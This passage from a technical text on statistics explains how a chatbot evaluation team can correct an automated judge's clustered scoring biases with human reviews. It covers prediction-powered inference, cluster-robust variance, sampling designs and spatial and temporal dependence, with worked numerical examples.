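Adding the discrepancy δ greatly changes what the data show about the slope β, because δ could account for part of an apparent slope. *On the Bayesian calibration of expensive computer models with input dependent parameters* (2017) warns that a discrepancy term can lead to bias or overconfidence and recommends using realistic prior knowledge about it. The chatbot team might have such knowledge if people had reviewed A's scores on similar topics in an earlier evaluation.

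It may also help if quality varies from answer to answer while bias covers whole topics, because the model can then attribute score differences within a topic to quality. But it still can't distinguish a topic with good answers from one with overrated answers, and the team would have to know in advance the scales at which quality and bias vary.

Adding judges solves only part of the problem. Mahmood and colleagues correct differences between judges without human labels by removing each judge's unusual leniency or strictness in each language. To estimate it, they take the judge's average score in that language, subtract the judge's overall average and the language's average across judges, then add back the average of all scores. Suppose judge A averages 80 for English answers and 60 for Spanish ones, while judge B averages 70 for both. The correction gives both judges averages of 75 for English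 and 65 for Spanish.

Both judges now score the Spanish answers ten points lower than the English ones. If people would rate the two languages equally, both judges score Spanish too low relative to English, and no one could tell from the scores alone. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that correcting a shift common to all the judges would require human labels or another trusted reference. Their correction can still help where judges differ. On a separate set of multilingual comparisons, it raised the judges' agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%.

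Human reviews measure quality without A's bias, so the difference between A's score and the human grade for the same answer is a noisy estimate of that bias. If ten people each review one medical answer, the standard deviation of the estimated quality falls from 0.077 to about 0.060, given the review noise variance of 0.06 from the data fusion section. Fifty reviews would lower it to about 0.037. When A has already scored every answer in the pool, the main purpose of human reviews is therefore to map A's bias.

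### Spreading or concentrating the reviews

The team could spread its 200 reviews over all 20 topics or concentrate them in a few. Concentrating them may be convenient, for example if a pharmacist can review 40 medical answers in one sitting. In either case, the team corrects A's average score with prediction-powered inference.

Suppose first that the human grades have no noise. With ten reviews in each topic, the sample includes every topic's bias in the right proportion, so only errors on individual answers contribute to the variance:

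0.028 / 200 = 0.00014

The standard error is 0.012. With 40 reviews in each of five randomly chosen topics, the estimate also depends on which topics the team draws:

(0.012 / 5) × (1 − 5/20) + 0.028 / 200 = 0.00194

The factor 1 − 5/20 adjusts for the five topics being a quarter of the topics in the pool. The standard error is now 0.044, almost four times as large. The table also shows the results with review noise.

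| Choice of 200 answers | Standard error, exact grades | Standard error, noisy grades |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in each of 20 topics | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Random sample of the whole pool | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 40 in each of five random topics | 0.044 | 0.047 |

Most of the benefit comes from not concentrating reviews in a few topics. A random sample of the whole pool does nearly as well as an equal number from each topic, because it usually includes most topics in roughly the right proportions. Reviewing more answers from the same five topics would hardly help, since the standard error would be about 0.042 even if people reviewed all 2,500 answers in them.

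The team could also underestimate the uncertainty of the concentrated design. If it treated the 200 errors as independent, it would calculate a standard error of about 0.014, and its 95% interval would contain the true average less than half the time.

Ten reviews per topic is still a small number for mapping A's bias. With noisy grades, each topic's average error has a standard error of √(0.088/10), or about 0.09, which is nearly as large as the standard deviation of 0.11 between the topics' true biases. The team should therefore pull the topic estimates towards the overall average, as kriging does, instead of correcting each topic by its own ten reviews alone.

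### Unknown and new clusters

The team may not know which clusters matter, and might spread its reviews over topics when A's errors depend on the length of the answer. If it still draws at random within each topic, the estimate of the pool average stays unbiased, and with exact grades its standard error is only slightly higher, at about 0.014 instead of 0.012. The mistake affects the map more, because averages by topic would hide the effect of length.

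After the reviews, the team can look for clusters by comparing A's average error across topics, languages, lengths and chatbot versions. But even if A had the same bias everywhere, the largest of 20 topic averages, each based on ten noisy reviews, would be about 0.19 above the overall average by chance. A few new reviews in a topic that stands out would show whether the difference is real.

Small clusters are easy to miss. A random sample of 200 has about a 13% chance of containing no answers from a group that makes up 1% of the pool. If A overrated every answer in that group by 0.5, the pool average would rise by only half a percentage point, which is small compared with the standard error. But a team whose sample contained none of those answers would miss a serious failure of the judge, which matters if the group is drug-dose questions.

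A new cluster may also appear after the reviews. Suppose 10% of next month's answers concern a topic that wasn't in the pool. The earlier reviews contain no direct evidence about A's bias there. If A's topic biases still have a standard deviation of 0.11, the new topic adds 1.1 points of uncertainty to the overall average. A co-kriging model can allow for this if the new answers are far from the reviewed ones in its distance measure. But the model won't raise its stated uncertainty if a new chatbot version makes new mistakes in familiar wording, or if A's developer updates the judge. The team therefore needs a few random reviews each month, including in topics where A has done well before.

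### What random selection protects

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the pool average no matter how grader A's errors cluster. If the team draws its 200 answers individually and with equal probability, the ordinary standard error for prediction-powered inference is also correct.

This protection depends on using the right selection probabilities. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the original method assumes every case is equally likely to be labeled. If the chance depends on the case's features and the team ignores this, the estimate may stay wrong no matter how many labels the team collects. Dividing each error by its case's selection probability solves the problem.

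Random selection also supports conclusions only about this pool, not about future conversations. Suppose the 20 topics are a sample of everything users might ask about, and quality has a variance of 0.012 between topics. The difference between this pool's average quality and the long-run average then has a variance of about 0.012/20 = 0.0006. Adding this to the sampling variance of 0.0005 raises the standard error from 2.2 points to 3.3. Reviewing more answers from the same pool would reduce only the sampling variance.

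### Cluster-Robust PPI

*Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) extends prediction-powered inference to cases where a grader's errors cluster across similar outputs. The method treats the clusters as a random sample from a larger population and allows any pattern of dependence within each cluster. People may have labelled all, some or none of the cases in a cluster.

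Let n be the number of reviewed answers and m the number of unreviewed ones. Let f̄ be the average automated score and λ the weight on the scores. Each answer then makes this contribution to the error of the estimate:

reviewed answer: (y − estimate) − λ(f − f̄)

unreviewed answer: λ(n/m)(f − f̄)

The method adds up the contributions within each cluster to get a total T, and then calculates:

variance of the estimate = (1/n²) Σ T²

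Squaring each cluster's total instead of each answer's contribution keeps the products between answers in the same cluster, as in Miller's formula. The method also chooses λ, the weight given to the automated scores, to minimize this variance, so the weight accounts for clustering.

Broska and Howes tested the method on 67,062 frames from 2,266 Japanese television news broadcasts. People had recorded which politicians appeared in each frame, and a face recognition system provided the automated labels. The target was the share of time the prime minister was on screen, which was 10.9%. The system's errors had a correlation of 0.50 within a broadcast.

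Each of 2,500 repetitions drew 2,266 broadcasts at random with replacement and revealed some of the human labels. The 95% intervals from standard PPI contained the true share only 25% to 54% of the time, depending on the number of labels and how they were spread. The corrected intervals contained it 93% to 95% of the time in all but one setting. When people labelled every frame in only 5% of the broadcasts, coverage fell to 88% because there were few labelled clusters.

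Using the automated labels alone was worse still. The system missed 18% of the prime minister's appearances, so its estimate was about 1.8 points too low. Even with clustered standard errors, its intervals contained the true share only about 20% of the time. Clustering the standard errors accounts for variation between clusters but doesn't remove bias in the overall average.

The results also support spreading the labels. Labelling whole broadcasts, rather than spreading the labels over all of them, nearly doubled the error when people labelled 5% of the frames, but raised it by at most 7% when they labelled at least half. The automated scores helped less when the labels were spread out, lowering the error by 17% when people labelled 5% of the frames and by no more than 5% with larger shares. Most of the remaining error came from which broadcasts were in the sample, and the automated scores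 couldn't reduce that part.

The chatbot team should check the method's assumptions before using it. The clusters must be independent, and every answer within a cluster must have the same chance of review. That chance can't depend on the judge's scores or on earlier human grades, which excludes the active rules in the previous sections. The method also allows only one kind of cluster, so it can't handle both topics and languages. Its guarantee assumes many clusters, and it has no correction for small numbers. Clustering the pool by conversation gives 2,000 clusters, which is plenty, but clustering by topic gives only 20.

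### Dependence across space and time

Sometimes nobody knows the selection probabilities, for instance because reviewers chose which answers to grade. Shirota (2026), in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, studies what can go wrong when prediction errors cluster in space. A common remedy is calibration, which adjusts the sample to match the pool on known features. If the adjustment is incomplete, it leaves this error:

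displacement = (1/N) Σ dᵢΔᵢ

Here N is the size of the pool, Δᵢ is the human grade minus the automated score, and dᵢ is how much the method overweights or underweights case i.

For example, suppose the pool has two topics of equal size. People grade answers 0.1 higher than A does in the first topic and 0.1 lower in the second, so A's overall average is right. But reviewers pick answers from the first topic three times as often. Relative to a fair weight of 1, the first topic gets 1.5 and the second gets 0.5, so d is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The displacement is ½(0.5 × 0.1) + ½(−0.5 × −0.1) = 0.05. More reviews would shrink the standard error, but the estimate would still be 0.05 too high.

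Clustering makes such a displacement more likely, because the products in the sum don't cancel when A's errors are similar across a topic that reviewers also favour. If the errors were unrelated from one answer to the next, the products would mostly cancel in a large pool. Standard errors don't reveal the problem, because they measure only how much the estimate varies from sample to sample.

Shirota also shows that a correction can fix the estimate of an average without fixing the estimate of a slope (how one quantity changes with another). Suppose people accept 80% of both short and long answers, but A's average is 0.7 for short ones and 0.9 for long ones. If there are equal numbers of each, A's average error is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. The team would estimate the pool average correctly but wrongly conclude that long answers are 20 points better. To study length, the team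 has to correct A's errors separately at different lengths.

Rizvi, Burt and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-powered inference for time series across space*, deal with errors that are similar on nearby days. Their motivating case is an insurer with a long record of the weather at many locations but only a short record of claims. They use the recent claims to correct predictions for the earlier years, and then estimate the long-run average at each location. To allow for dependence over time, they replace the usual variance with:

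γ₀ + 2 Σₕ [1 − h/(L + 1)] γₕ

γ₀ is the ordinary variance, γₕ is the covariance between values h days apart, and L is the longest gap in the sum. The weight in brackets falls as the gap grows.

In simulations with 121 locations, 4,000 days with known outcomes and 16,000 without, intervals that ignored the dependence contained the true average 31% to 33% of the time, compared with about 93% for the corrected intervals. Both methods used the same estimate, but the corrected intervals were more than four times as wide. Rizvi and colleagues have only sketched a proof that their intervals are valid. They also assume that the average outcome and its pattern of dependence stay the same over time, which would probably not hold for a chatbot's quality when its developer releases a new version.

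Another of their simulations applies to any team that tunes a judge on human reviews. They trained a predictor on 100 of 1,000 labelled time points and used the other 900 to estimate its bias. When they spaced the training points evenly across the period, the predictor's true bias on the unlabelled data was −0.080, but the estimate was only −0.001. Every test point had a training point close by, so the predictor looked better than it was. When they trained on a single block at the end, the true bias was larger, at −0.606, but the estimate was −0.602, so the corrected result was more accurate. If the chatbot team uses some of its reviews to tune judge A, it should check the judge on answers from other conversations, preferably on other topics.
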